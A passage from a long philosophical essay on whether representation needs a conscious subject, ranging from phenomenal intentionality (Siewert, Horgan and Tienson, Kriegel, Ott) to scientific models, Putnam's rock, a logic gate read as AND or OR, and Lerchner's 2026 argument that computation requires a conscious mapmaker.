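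Frankish suggests that the brain monitors its reactions only in outline, but this does not seem enough to explain why the conviction that felt qualities exist is so stubborn. A road map leaves out potholes, yet nobody who uses one finds it unthinkable that the road has some. Kammerer proposes that we have a built-in theory of the mind on which something's appearing to us just is our having an experience with a felt quality. Saying that felt qualities only appear to exist would then sound contradictory even if it were true. This is ingenious, but Strawson could accept that we think of appearances in this way and add that we do so because that is what they are. We can't tell which of them is right from how stubborn the conviction is.

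### Who it seems to

If a seeming is a representation, we can still ask who has it. Dennett answered that many events in the brain fix content, and none of them is the act of an inner author. We interpret what a person says as the story of a single subject, but he compared this subject to an object's centre of gravity, which is useful in calculations but is not a part of the object. For Frankish, the "you" to whom the wall seems yellow is a whole physical organism. Dretske and Tye would presumably say something similar, because they define an experience by what it does for a creature with beliefs. On Rosenthal's theory, a higher-order thought represents the thinker herself as being in pain, and she need not have a self apart from the person other people can see.

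The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks these answers leave something out. He argues in *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005) that every experience is given to someone in a way it is given to nobody else. When two friends taste the same soup, each has her own tasting and doesn't have to work out whose it is. Zahavi calls this first-personal character the *minimal self*, by which he doesn't mean a separate thing that owns the experiences.

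Nida-Rümelin agrees that in every experience something is given to a subject, but thinks it is a mistake to treat this as an extra property of experiences called "for-me-ness". On her account, the basic fact is that something, such as a blue sky, is present to someone. The subject is also aware of having the experience, but only in the sense that having it makes a difference to what the subject's present state is like, and this awareness adds nothing to the experience itself. This avoids Brentano's regress, because there is no second act or second object. But Nida-Rümelin starts from the claim that something is phenomenally given to someone, and Dennett would ask what that amounts to beyond a judgment.

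David Hume wrote in 1739 that when he looked for a self, he always found some particular perception, such as heat or cold, but never anything that had the perceptions. Many Buddhist philosophers deny that experience has an owner, and Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, only brains that represent themselves as having one. Zahavi can agree with much of this, since his minimal self is not an object that Hume could have found.

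Some people with schizophrenia say that thoughts in their minds belong to somebody else, which might look like experience without the character Zahavi describes. Zahavi replies that such a patient complains about thoughts in *her* mind, so they must be given to her, and she denies only that she is their author. That seems a fair description of the complaint, but it makes his claim hard to test. In *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), Metzinger collected more than 500 reports from meditators, some of whom describe being aware without any sense of being someone. Zahavi can point out that these people remember the episodes as their own. But a man engrossed in a film may also remember the car chase without remembering any awareness of himself, and he would never say that nobody saw it. It is unclear what a meditator would have to remember to report that an experience had been given to no one.

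## Since 1998: representation explained by conscious experience

Explaining all representation by seeming, and all seeming by representation, is circular. One way out is to hold that an experience is about something simply because of what it is like to have it, and that everything else that is about something owes this at least partly to experience. Brentano and Husserl held similar views, but the current debate dates from Charles Siewert's *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998) and two papers that circulated in the late 1990s, one by Brian Loar and one by Terence Horgan and John Tienson. The papers introduced the name *phenomenal intentionality* for aboutness that comes purely from what it is like to be in a state.

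David Bourget and Angela Mendelovici, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), both defend this approach. Their revision of May 2026 distinguishes three claims:

- *Strong:* all intentionality is phenomenal intentionality. Only a few philosophers hold this, among them David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Mendelovici.
- *Moderate:* all intentionality either is phenomenal or derives at least partly from intentionality that is. Searle, Loar, Horgan, Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and Adam Pautz have held versions of this claim, which is what philosophers usually mean by the *phenomenal intentionality theory*.
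- *Weak:* some intentionality is phenomenal. Even Dretske and Tye accept this in effect, because they identify experiences with representations of a certain kind.

Only the strong and moderate claims imply that everything that is about something depends on experience. Neither defines experience, so if consciousness consists in tracking the environment, the phenomenal intentionality theory and a theory like Dretske's could both be true.

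### A look that can be wrong

Two crossed strokes of ink mean "ten" or "wrong answer" only because people use them that way. Siewert argued that when it looks to a woman as if there is something X-shaped in front of her, nobody has to interpret the look. In outline:

1. When she is in a conscious state of this kind, it looks to her as if there is something X-shaped there, just because she is in that state.
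2. If it looks that way to her, she is accurate if there is such a thing and inaccurate if there isn't.
3. So her conscious state makes her accurate or inaccurate.
4. A state that makes someone accurate or inaccurate has content.
5. So her conscious state has content.

One objection to the third step is that experience always comes with an interpretation, and only the interpretation is accurate or inaccurate. Siewert tries to rule this out over more than twenty pages. The Müller-Lyer illusion supports his reply, because someone who has measured the lines interprets them as equal, but the way they look is still inaccurate.

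In 2001 Brie Gertler suggested that Siewert might have the order backwards. If having a certain content automatically produced a certain experience, the two would occur together in every case he describes, but the content would explain the experience. Siewert replied in 2004, but the five steps alone don't exclude her alternative.

Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, adds a case in which a woman watches pictures of red apples on a monitor while her brain is connected to a machine that can swap her colour experiences. After three seconds, an operator either replaces the picture with one of a green apple or presses a button that makes red things look green to her. She can't tell which has happened, because the apple seems to change either way. Kriegel concludes that her experience is directed at the world by its nature. The case shows that she would mistake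 a change in her brain for a change in the apple. But Tye would expect the same result, since he thinks an experience is itself a representation of the world, so the case is no answer to Gertler.

### Two beings with the same experiences

Horgan and Tienson tried to show that experience fixes most of what people think about. They began with sight. Someone who sees a red pen on a table, with a chair behind it, sees the red as belonging to the pen and the pen as lying in a room, so the experience already has content. They then argued that conscious thoughts have a feel of their own. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same in a reader's head either way, but Horgan and Tienson held that the two readings feel different.

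They then compared *phenomenal duplicates*, beings who have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives, whatever their bodies and surroundings. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Phenomenal duplicates share many of the contents of their perceptual experiences.
2. Accepting what one sees also has a feel, so they share their beliefs about what they see.
3. Other thoughts, such as wondering whether to cook meatloaf for dinner, have a feel too, so they share many of these as well.
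4. So experience alone fixes a large part of what they think.

In *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, Wilson (2003) reports testing the link between thought and feeling on himself. When he first thought that George Bush was president of the United States, he experienced images and sounds of a televised speech. After doodling and wandering around the room, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing "distinctly Bush-like". So it seems that thoughts with the same content can feel different.

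Defenders can allow for a thought that feels different on two occasions. Two slightly different experiences might represent exactly the same shade of red, and several feelings might likewise each be enough for a thought to be about Bush. But this doesn't account for a thought that has no relevant feel on the second occasion. Wilson admitted that he could have been wrong about his experience, or even about what he was thinking. He recommended trying the exercise on a class of students. Their reports vary wildly, which is a reason not to rely much on anyone's report, including Horgan and Tienson's.

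Mendelovici has described a case that depends less on images and inner speech. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, and both look like circles. Suppose one woman looks at a megagon and thinks "that's a megagon", while another, who wrongly believes that "megagon" means a thousand-sided figure, looks at a chiliagon and thinks the same words. They have the same images and inner speech but different thoughts. If their experiences differ, the difference must come from the thoughts, but it is far from obvious that their experiences do differ. Preston Lennon argued in 2023 that conscious thinking can't consist only of imagery, because people with aphantasia think consciously even though they can't form mental images. That doesn't show that each thought has a feel rich enough to settle what it is about, and Loar, Bourget and Mendelovici all deny that thoughts have such a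 feel.

Wilson also questioned whether we can imagine phenomenal duplicates as easily as Horgan and Tienson suppose. On some theories, seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings with a moving body. To someone who accepts such a theory, an isolated brain that sees what I see is no more conceivable than a box of air that does. People have vivid dreams while lying almost still, which suggests that experience doesn't require moving at the time. But unlike the isolated brain in these examples, dreamers have had bodies all their lives.

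### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Another argument starts from how precise our thoughts seem to be. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as its ears and legs. Whatever causes a woman to think "rabbit" therefore involves both, and natural selection could not have favoured a response to one without favouring a response to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary Martian who knows every physical fact about Earth and still can't tell which she is thinking about. Yet she is surely thinking about rabbits. George Graham, Horgan and Tienson concluded that her experience determines which she is thinking about.

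They could say the same about arithmetic. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation called *quus*, which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so 60 quus 3 is 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, her answers fit quus as well as plus, though we would say she meant plus.

In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel gives the general form of the argument. Only phenomenal intentionality has determinate content in itself, and only something with determinate content in itself can be the basic source of intentionality. Phenomenal intentionality is therefore the only basic kind.

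The first premise is true only if thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts. It may feel different to a philosopher who has just learned the second phrase, but the unfamiliar words could be causing the difference. The arithmetical case is harder because plus and quus give different answers to infinitely many sums the woman has never considered. It is difficult to see how a feeling she has while adding 2 and 3 could settle what she ought to say about all of them, and Kripke argued that no feeling could settle this.

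Pautz, who accepts the phenomenal intentionality theory, rejects this argument for it. If all the physical facts together leave content open, and experience settles it, then experience is something beyond the physical facts. Anyone who thinks experiences are physical must therefore reject a premise. They might say that the Martian has all the relevant facts but can't infer the content from them. Or they might agree with Dennett that our thoughts are less determinate than they seem to us.

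Pautz and Mendelovici prefer to test theories like Dretske's on colour. These theories imply that an experience of yellow represents a way of reflecting light. But a lemon looks as if it is covered in a simple quality, not as if it has a way of reflecting light. Pautz and Mendelovici hold that the experience represents this simple quality, whether or not any lemon has it. A follower of Dretske can answer that an experience may represent something without revealing what it is, just as people saw water for thousands of years without seeing that it was H2O.

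### An apple for a brain in a vat

Kriegel (2013), in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, imagines a brain exactly like his that has been in a vat since his birth. A machine stimulates the brain at random and, by luck, gives it the same inputs that his own brain has received. Whenever the machine is in state S1, the brain has an experience like Kriegel's when he sees an apple.

On the traditional view, the brain's experience represents an apple. Many philosophers influenced by Putnam say that it represents S1, because S1 is what regularly causes experiences of that type. Kriegel thinks it is "really quite a silly question" which side is right. On his view, the experience *tracks* S1 and *presents* an apple to its subject. He calls tracking *objective representation* and presenting *subjective representation*. He doesn't define either kind further, and asks us to include in each whatever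 is sufficiently like its example.

We normally overlook the difference, he says, because when someone sees an apple her experience tracks and presents the same thing. He describes four cases in which they come apart:

| Case | What the state tracks | What it presents to its subject |
|---|---|---|
| The brain in the vat | S1 | An apple |
| A person with inverted colour experience in a snowstorm | White snow | Something soft and black falling from the sky |
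| The rings of a tree | The tree's age | Nothing |
| A soul alone in empty space, whose experiences happen to match yours | Nothing | Whatever yours present to you |

The brain in the vat shows that two subjects can differ in objective representation and agree in subjective representation. The snowstorm shows the reverse, since the person with inverted colours tracks the same snow as everyone else. The tree has only objective representation, and the soul only subjective. Kriegel is distinguishing two concepts, so he needs only a coherent description of the soul, even if such a soul is impossible.

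The tree is a questionable example of representation. Some trees grow two rings in a single year, and a botanist who counts them will get the age wrong, but nothing has gone wrong in the tree. In the magnetic bacterium, by contrast, a bar magnet makes the state false on Millikan's theory. The false state doesn't track oxygen or present it to anybody. So if objective representation is to cover theories like hers, it must include having the function of tracking something, not just tracking it.

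### Three ways to deal with the apple

Kriegel uses the distinction to argue that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan are incomplete. He presents three claims that are each attractive but can't all be true:

1. Some mental states represent subjectively.
2. Their doing so doesn't consist in any kind of objective representation.
3. Once we have explained objective representation, no mental representation is left to explain.

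An *eliminativist* rejects the first. She might say that what the brain's states track explains everything the brain does, so we needn't suppose that anything presents an apple to it. Kriegel answers that we need subjective representation even to describe what has to be explained, namely that the brain has an experience as of an apple. If she replies that this is not really representation, he points out that it has the usual marks of intentionality. The experience presents an apple although there is no apple, much as Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none. The brain may also have different experiences of the morning star and the evening star, although they are the same planet.

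Dennett and Frankish could instead say that the brain only judges that there is an apple, and that nothing else presents an apple to it. But they would then have to explain why the judgment is about an apple rather than S1, since the brain has never had contact with apples.

A *reductivist* rejects the second claim and tries to reduce subjective representation to tracking. Kriegel considers three attempts. The first starts from something that both brains track, such as activity in the part of the brain where signals from the eyes would normally arrive. But the experience presents an apple, so the reductivist still has to explain how tracking brain activity amounts to presenting an apple. The second is that an experience presents whatever it tracks, provided that the subject can detect the tracking by introspection. This fails because the envatted brain doesn't track apples.

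According to the third attempt, an experience presents an apple if a higher-order state represents that experience as tracking an apple. Kriegel finds this more promising, and developed an account of this kind in 2011. But the envatted brain has no obvious way to acquire a higher-order state about tracking apples, since it has never had anything that tracked them.

A *nonreductivist* rejects the third claim and treats tracking and experience as sources of two different kinds of representation. A nonreductivist can still think that experience is physical, because subjective representation might consist in brain activity even if it doesn't consist in tracking. But they have to explain why the two kinds agree whenever someone sees an apple in good light. Kriegel says that this agreement "can hardly be an accident". He claims to have shown only that existing theories are incomplete without either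 a reduction or a separate account, not that every possible reduction fails.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

If Kriegel is right, the question whether representation needs someone to whom things seem is partly verbal. Subjective representation needs someone because the term means presenting something to a subject, but objective representation doesn't. A follower of Brentano who says that nothing unconscious represents and a follower of Millikan who says that bacteria do could then both be right, because they could be using "represent" in different senses.

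But they could still disagree about whether one kind depends on the other. In his 2007 article Kriegel argued that all representation derives from conscious representation:

1. Something is a representation only if it could represent what it does *to* someone.
2. So something is a representation in and of itself, and not derivatively, only if it could represent to someone in and of itself.
3. Only conscious representations can do that.

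If you see a rabbit consciously, your experience represents the rabbit to you, whereas an unconscious perception represents the rabbit, "but not to you". A botanist can use a tree's rings to represent its age only because she has a further mental state about the rings.

The first step is easy to accept, since a suitably informed person could use almost anything as a representation, but the second doesn't follow from it. Any mountain could have someone at the top, and a mountain has its height without a climber, but it doesn't follow that a mountain could have someone at the top without a climber. Similarly, a state of the visual system could be about a rabbit in itself but not be about a rabbit to anyone until a neuroscientist interpreted it.

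A follower of Millikan could also accept every step of the argument except the last, and say that a signal represents something *to* the mechanism that uses it. Kriegel replies that this is the wrong sense of "to", because the mechanism is only part of a person and the content isn't present to anyone. That is true, but his reply shows that his first step already requires a person, which Millikan never thought necessary.

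Kriegel's other argument starts from the regress that Peirce and Husserl faced, in which each interpretation needs another. He calls conscious states the only natural candidates for ending it, either because they interpret themselves, as hearing does in Brentano's account, by being aware of itself, or because they don't need interpreting. But nothing interprets the bacterium's magnetic state either, and on Millikan's theory its content comes from the history of such states. The regress shows that some representations must have content without an interpreter, but not that they must be conscious.

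### What a sleeper believes

Beliefs that persist in deep sleep are a problem for the view that all aboutness comes from experience. In an example from *Consciousness is underived intentionality* (Bourget 2010), a man in deep sleep still believes that monkeys like bananas, though nothing is going on in his mind. Galen Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici reply that his belief has no content while he sleeps. Strawson writes, "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state." On his account, it is only to be disposed to have such states. Other defenders of the experience-based view accept that the sleeping man's belief has content, and have proposed three ways it could get that content from experience.

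Searle and Bourget treat the man's belief as a disposition to have experiences. They hold that it is about monkeys because, if someone asked him, he would consciously think that monkeys like bananas. Christopher Peacocke described a difficulty for this view in 1998. A manager might sincerely think, whenever the question comes up, that women are as capable as men, and yet always give the important work to men. Because of how he behaves, we would naturally say that he has a sexist belief he isn't aware of, although he is not disposed to think it consciously.

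Loar, Horgan, Tienson and Graham hold that an unconscious state gets its content from its functional role in a network that includes conscious states. Suppose a woman thinks that if the shop closes at five she must leave now, and a moment later gets up, thinking that she must leave now. She never consciously thought that the shop closes at five, but some state of hers supplied that step, and on this view that is why the state is about the shop. The manager's sexist belief could get its content in the same way, from its effects on how candidates strike him.

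If the links explain so much, why does the network need experience at all? Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, replies that such links, or "conceptual roles", can't give a thought its content by themselves. They specify which states lead to which, and the same pattern might fit thoughts about something other than shops. Experience is supposed to settle what the thoughts are about. But Dretske would settle this by what the states track, so Loar's reply succeeds only if tracking can't settle it.

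On Kriegel's own account, a man's unconscious state is about monkeys if a perfectly rational interpreter, who knew all the facts about his experiences, behaviour and brain, would consciously interpret it that way. The same goes for words and pictures. The interpreter doesn't have to exist, just as Peirce's potential interpretant doesn't. But any good reasons she has for her interpretation must lie in facts about the man, such as what causes the state and what it makes him do. Those facts would then seem to settle the content without her. If they don't, it is unclear why another ideal interpreter would have to agree with her.

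The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement with Strawson may be partly about words, because most of these philosophers think a belief like the sleeping man's is some kind of disposition to have conscious thoughts. That seems right about the sleeping man, but it is less plausible about states that are active without being conscious. Wilson, for example, was surprised to notice one evening that he had been squinting at his papers as the room grew dark. His wish to go on reading had apparently been guiding his eyes for some time.

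### Perceiving without experience

Wilson could become aware of his wish, but DF, the woman who could post a card through a slot whose angle she couldn't report, apparently could not become aware of the state that guided her hand. If that state represented the slot's angle, it may be a counterexample to the moderate claim.

Searle and Mendelovici deny that such states represent anything. Mendelovici points out that this needn't conflict with the science. Everyone can agree that the state varied with the angle of the slot, that it controlled the turn of DF's wrist, that it didn't feel like anything, and that scientists find it useful to treat it as if it represented the angle. They disagree only about whether it did represent the angle. But if treating it that way explains why her hand turned correctly, and would also explain why it turned wrongly if the state were wrong, those who deny that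 it represented the angle should say what more is required. They can't just answer "an experience", because whether representation needs one is what is in dispute.

Bourget suggests that such a state gets its aboutness from the rest of the organism. If we imagine removing the relevant part of DF's brain from her body and keeping it active, it no longer seems to represent anything. This intuition is reasonable, but removing the part cuts its connection to her hand as well as to her experience, so we can't tell from the example which connection mattered.

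Bourget and Pitt have also suggested that some states we call unconscious may be experiences that we aren't aware of having. Pitt defends the idea in *The Quality of Thought* (2024), and Sam Coleman has argued for something similar in work since 2022. On this view, DF would have had an experience of the angle as it guided her hand, without being aware of it. This preserves the claim that all aboutness comes from experience, but makes it very hard to test, because DF's denial that she saw the angle would no longer count as evidence against it. The suggestion also weakens the link with seeming, because an experience that a person isn't aware of may not present anything *to* her in the sense that Kriegel thought essential.

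### From experience to this boulder

Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, argues that defenders of phenomenal intentionality have said almost nothing about what makes a conscious perception about one particular thing. In his example, a woman called Jane rests her hand on a mossy boulder near a waterfall. Even if experience explains why her state is about anything at all, they still need to explain why it is about the boulder and not the waterfall.

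Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can't easily say that Jane's experience is about a boulder because the boulder causes it. On their view, what an experience is about depends only on what it is like, and a brain in a vat could have the same experience with no boulder nearby. Ott concludes that the connection must depend only on the nature of the experience and of the boulder, and the only such connection he can find is resemblance. On this account, when Jane sees a black cube, her experience in some way has the cube's shape. Ott knows that most philosophers consider resemblance a hopeless account of representation, and he invites them to treat his article as an argument against phenomenal intentionality instead.

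Two cubes resemble each other without either representing the other. Ott replies that resemblance determines only what a representation is about, and that something else must make the state a representation, such as the orderly way experience changes as Jane moves around. The same reply covers Putnam's example of the ant, whose track resembles Churchill but isn't a representation.

A more serious problem is that Jane's experience resembles every black cube of the same size equally well. Ott replies that she also experiences the cube's surroundings and how they change over several minutes, and few places would match all of that. But an exact copy of her surroundings on a distant planet would match it perfectly, and her experience would still not be about the cube there. Ott accepts that some lack of specificity is a drawback of the theory.

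Kriegel would question whether an experience has to be related to anything in order to be about something. In the 2007 article he notes that people can think about Bigfoot, the ape-like creature of North American legend, although nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist. He concludes that thinking about Bigfoot is not a relation. It is more like walking slowly, where "slowly" describes how someone walks rather than a second thing she is related to. Similarly, someone who pictures Bigfoot thinks "Bigfoot-wise" because of what her experience is like. This explains how she can think about Bigfoot, but it makes Ott's question more pressing when there really is a boulder.

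Pautz and Bourget hold the opposite view, that experience is itself a relation to something outside the mind, such as an abstract property like squareness, which exists whether or not anything is square. That would connect Jane with a shape and a texture, but still not with a particular boulder.

Loar's solution was to separate *purporting to refer* from referring. The phrase "the oldest dolphin in Andorra" purports to pick out an animal even if Andorra, which is landlocked, has no dolphins. His opponents reply that the phrase can do this only because "dolphin" refers to a real kind of animal, which it does because of how people have interacted with dolphins. Loar agreed that reference depends on such outside connections, but he held that purporting to refer does not, and that an isolated brain's thoughts would purport to refer exactly as ours do.

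In an example from the Stanford entry, Alice has a brother called Bob. On a distant copy of Earth, Twin Alice has the same experiences and also has a brother called Bob. When each thinks "Bob is happy", her thought is true only if her own brother is happy. Following Loar, many defenders of the theory say that the two thoughts share one content, fixed by experience, which is roughly that a person with certain features and a certain name is happy. Each thought also has a second content, which depends on which Bob the thinker has actually met or heard about. Farkas and Pitt reject this second content. On their view, the two women think exactly the same thing, and their circumstances determine which brother has to be happy for it to be true. On both views, how things seem to Alice does not determine which Bob her thought depends on.

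## 1988 to 2026: whether a simulation needs someone to interpret it

The same equation fits a mass bouncing on a spring, a gently swinging pendulum and two atoms vibrating in a molecule, so the equation alone doesn't determine which of these a physicist is modelling. In *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, Giere (2004) says that the physicist decides. His formula for representation in science is "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or a group of them, X is a model and W is some part of the world. A later version adds that the users *intend* to use the model in this way.

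In the model of the spring, the force pulling the mass back is −*kx*, where *x* is the distance from its resting place and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. A mass *m* therefore takes 2π√(*m*/*k*) seconds to bounce once, which is about one second if *k* is 20 newtons per metre and *m* is half a kilogram. So far this is true only of an imaginary spring. Once the physicist applies it to the spring on her bench, she could be wrong, and she can check by timing the bounce with a stopwatch.

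Her purpose matters because it determines which features of the model count. James Watson modeled DNA with tin and cardboard, and nobody thought he was claiming that DNA contains tin. Engineers who study how water flows through pipes treat it as a continuous fluid, while physicists who study how it jostles tiny particles treat it as a collection of molecules. These models don't contradict each other because they serve different purposes. Van Fraassen's *Science as Representation* (2004) adds that a model may have to distort things to serve its purpose.

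### Used, made or taken

In a later book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Book of the week* review, Bas van Fraassen made a stronger claim. He wrote that nothing represents anything except in the sense that some things are "used, made, or taken" to do so. The reviewer's example is Francis Bacon's painting of Pope Innocent X, based on a portrait by Velázquez. Whether it represents the pope or Velázquez's canvas depends on how a viewer takes it. Frisch, in *Users, Structures, and Representation*, accepts the claim and concludes that there are no natural representations. He recognises the awkward possibility that a theory might then be about only the phenomena somebody has actually modelled. He answers that a use can extend to other cases of the same kind, so once a physicist has modelled one spring, her theory can apply to springs she hasn't modelled.

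The best argument for including a user is that likeness alone is not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* describes someone who writes down a random equation that happens to describe how warming water affects the breeding of a fish in the Colorado Rockies. Like the ant's track, the equation matches something without being about it. Otávio Bueno and Steven French reply that if models had no structural likeness to the world, their success would be a miracle. Structural likeness is a good explanation of why some models work, but the random equation has it too.

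Van Fraassen's claim is harder to accept for thoughts, such as the physicist's intention to use the equation, because it would restart the regress that worried Husserl.

Callender and Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, avoid this by treating models as ordinary cases of derived intentionality. In the first stage of their explanation, a model is about a bridge because its makers or users have mental states about the bridge and stipulate that the model stands for it. The second stage has to explain how those mental states come to be about the bridge, and Callender and Cohen don't choose a theory for it.

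On this view, a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if the people at the table agree that it does. A raised right hand makes a better map of Michigan than a left hand because it has roughly the right shape, but Callender and Cohen think the shape only makes the hand more useful. A stipulated representation can also be wrong. In 1775 Paul Revere and his friends arranged to hang one lantern in a Boston church if the British were coming by land, and two if by sea. One lantern would still have represented the British as coming by land even if they had been coming by sea.

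*There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2022) objects that a private stipulation is not enough in science. It argues from the history of the Lotka-Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey, that a scientific community has to license a model before the model represents anything scientifically. But an ecologist who invents a model of foxes and rabbits seems to be modelling foxes and rabbits even before she shows it to anyone. Perhaps her colleagues' approval makes the model part of science but isn't what makes it about foxes and rabbits.

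Unlike a salt shaker, a computer simulation goes through a long series of steps by itself, so it might seem to compute something even if nobody ever looks at the result.

### How a rock could run a program

On the usual account, a physical system *implements* a computation if we can map its physical states onto the states of the computation so that the two stay in step. Suppose the laws of physics take the system from state *p* to state *p*′, and the program goes from state A to state A′. The mapping *f* must then satisfy

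*f*(*p*) = A and *f*(*p*′) = A′.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that it is far too easy to match a program's states to an object's physical states. Suppose a program only alternates between A and B once a minute, and a rock is lying in a field. The rock is always warming, cooling or wearing away, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose its states over four minutes are *r*1, *r*2, *r*3 and *r*4. If "A" means "*r*1 or *r*3" and "B" means "*r*2 or *r*4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. The same method works for a longer program, with a longer list of states. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every program that has a finite number of states and no input or output.

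John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of moving molecules in it would match the program's structure.

Putnam's argument was awkward for anyone who thought, as Putnam once had, that running the right program was enough to have a mind. J. Mark Bishop has used it to argue that anyone who thinks this must also attribute conscious experience to rocks. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) repeat the argument and take it as a reason to deny that any computation is an intrinsic property of a physical thing.

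David Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) by requiring the mapping to cover what the system would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did. If a cloud had passed over the field in the second minute, the rock would have been in some state that is not on the list, and its next state might not have been one we call A. A working calculator, by contrast, would have given a different answer if someone had pressed different keys.

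Chalmers saw that this condition was still too weak for programs without input. An object that contained a reliable clock would go through its numbered states whatever else happened, and a dial on it could provide the program's alternative starting points. He therefore also required that the parts of a computational state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that those parts affect one another as the program specifies. A calculator stores different digits in different places, and changing one of them changes the later steps in the right way, but the rock has no part that corresponds to a single digit.

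Searle had anticipated this kind of reply. He agreed that a stricter definition, with causal conditions, might keep his wall from counting as running WordStar. But he thought the deeper problem was that nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. We can test this claim with a single logic gate.

### One gate, two functions

Bishop and Nasuto, who credit the example to Spencer and colleagues, describe a gate with two inputs and one output. The output is high, at 5 volts, only when both inputs are high.

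| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading if high means 1 | Reading if high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Chalmers's conditions don't favour either reading, because both fit what the gate would do with any input.

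The labels change which digit each voltage stands for and the name of the function, but not what the gate does to anything connected to it. Suppose two bank managers each have a key switch wired to one of the inputs, and an output of 5 volts opens the vault. The vault opens only when both managers turn their keys, even if an engineer calls the gate an OR gate.

The labels also can't make the gate compute every function of two inputs. There are 16 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four possible pairs of binary inputs. Even if we choose the meaning of "high" separately for each of the three wires, the gate can compute only eight of them. In all eight, one pair of inputs gives a different output from the other three. So no choice of labels can turn it into a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, because that gate outputs 1 for two pairs and 0 for the other two.

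Some circuits even compute the same function when we swap the labels 0 and 1 on every wire. One example is a circuit that adds three binary digits and gives the total as a two-digit binary number. When two of its inputs are high and one is low, the first output wire is high and the second is low. If high means 1, the circuit has added 1, 1 and 0 and got 10, which is binary for two. If high means 0, it has added 0, 0 and 1 and got 01, which is one. Both sums are right, and the same holds for every other input.

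Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer functions fit a circuit as it becomes more complex, but they say that what it computes always depends partly on the mapping. The adder shows that this dependence can be slight, because the swap changes which sum the circuit has done but the circuit still adds.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In March 2026 Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published an argument that such labels always come from a conscious being. According to Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, computation therefore can't be what produces consciousness. The argument runs roughly as follows:

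1. The physical world that people and machines deal with is continuous. A circuit can settle into stable states, such as a transistor holding at 5 volts. Lerchner calls this *discretization*, and it needs no observer.
2. Computation needs a finite set of symbols. Someone must decide that a whole range of slightly different voltages counts as one symbol, such as "1". Lerchner calls this *alphabetization*.
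3. Whoever does this must have concepts for the symbols to stand for. To have the concept of red, for example, one must have experienced red things and picked out what the experiences have in common.
4. So computation requires an experiencing agent, which Lerchner calls a *mapmaker*.
5. So consciousness comes before computation and can't result from it.

He then distinguishes *simulation* from *instantiation*. Simulating a process means manipulating physical tokens so that they track relations between somebody's concepts, while instantiating it means reproducing the physical process itself. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis in great detail without making any glucose. On this view, a computer that simulates a brain won't have experiences either, however large or accurate the simulation. Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of what it was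 physically made of and how that worked.

To show that the physics doesn't determine a single set of symbols, Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. With one key the series is a melody, with another it is the same melody backwards, and with a third it is a stream of share prices.

Lerchner seems right that nothing in the voltages makes them a melody rather than share prices. But the second step confuses grouping voltages with naming the groups. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event that the computation ignores, and Lerchner says it is the mapmaker who treats the two voltages as the same. Yet if the next transistor responds in the same way to both, the circuit already groups them together. Engineers designed it to do so, but it would keep doing so even if everyone forgot the design.

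Similarly, a bean plant's internal clock raises its leaves around dawn even in a dark cupboard. Lerchner says that an ordinary clock without a mapmaker is only moving metal and contains no time. That is plausible for a clock with a dial, because the position of its hands means three o'clock by convention. It is less plausible for the bean, whose leaves rise at the right hour although nobody reads its clock.

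Lerchner's own account requires some grouping that nobody performs deliberately. To avoid putting a little person inside the brain, he says that the mapmaker is the whole organism, and that its metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states. If a metabolism can do this without labelling anything, he needs a reason why a circuit can't. His reason is that the organism has experiences, so his argument depends on the third step, which says that an algorithm that sorts pictures of red things into a cluster has no concept of red because it has never experienced red. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality believe something close to this, but followers of Millikan or Dretske would reject it. The third step assumes an answer to their dispute, so it doesn't help to settle it.

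He also concedes that a robot with cameras and arms solves the part of the problem that concerns reference, because its internal symbols correspond to things outside it. He adds that an outside mapmaker calibrated the sensors and that the robot still experiences nothing. But if the robot's symbols refer to cups and tables while nothing seems any way to it, then a thing can have at least one kind of aboutness without being conscious.

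The fifth step has a further difficulty. People had to be conscious before they could have a *concept* of computation, but it doesn't follow that nothing computed before then. They also had to be conscious before they could have a concept of digestion, and digestion was already happening.

### Structure that needs no labels

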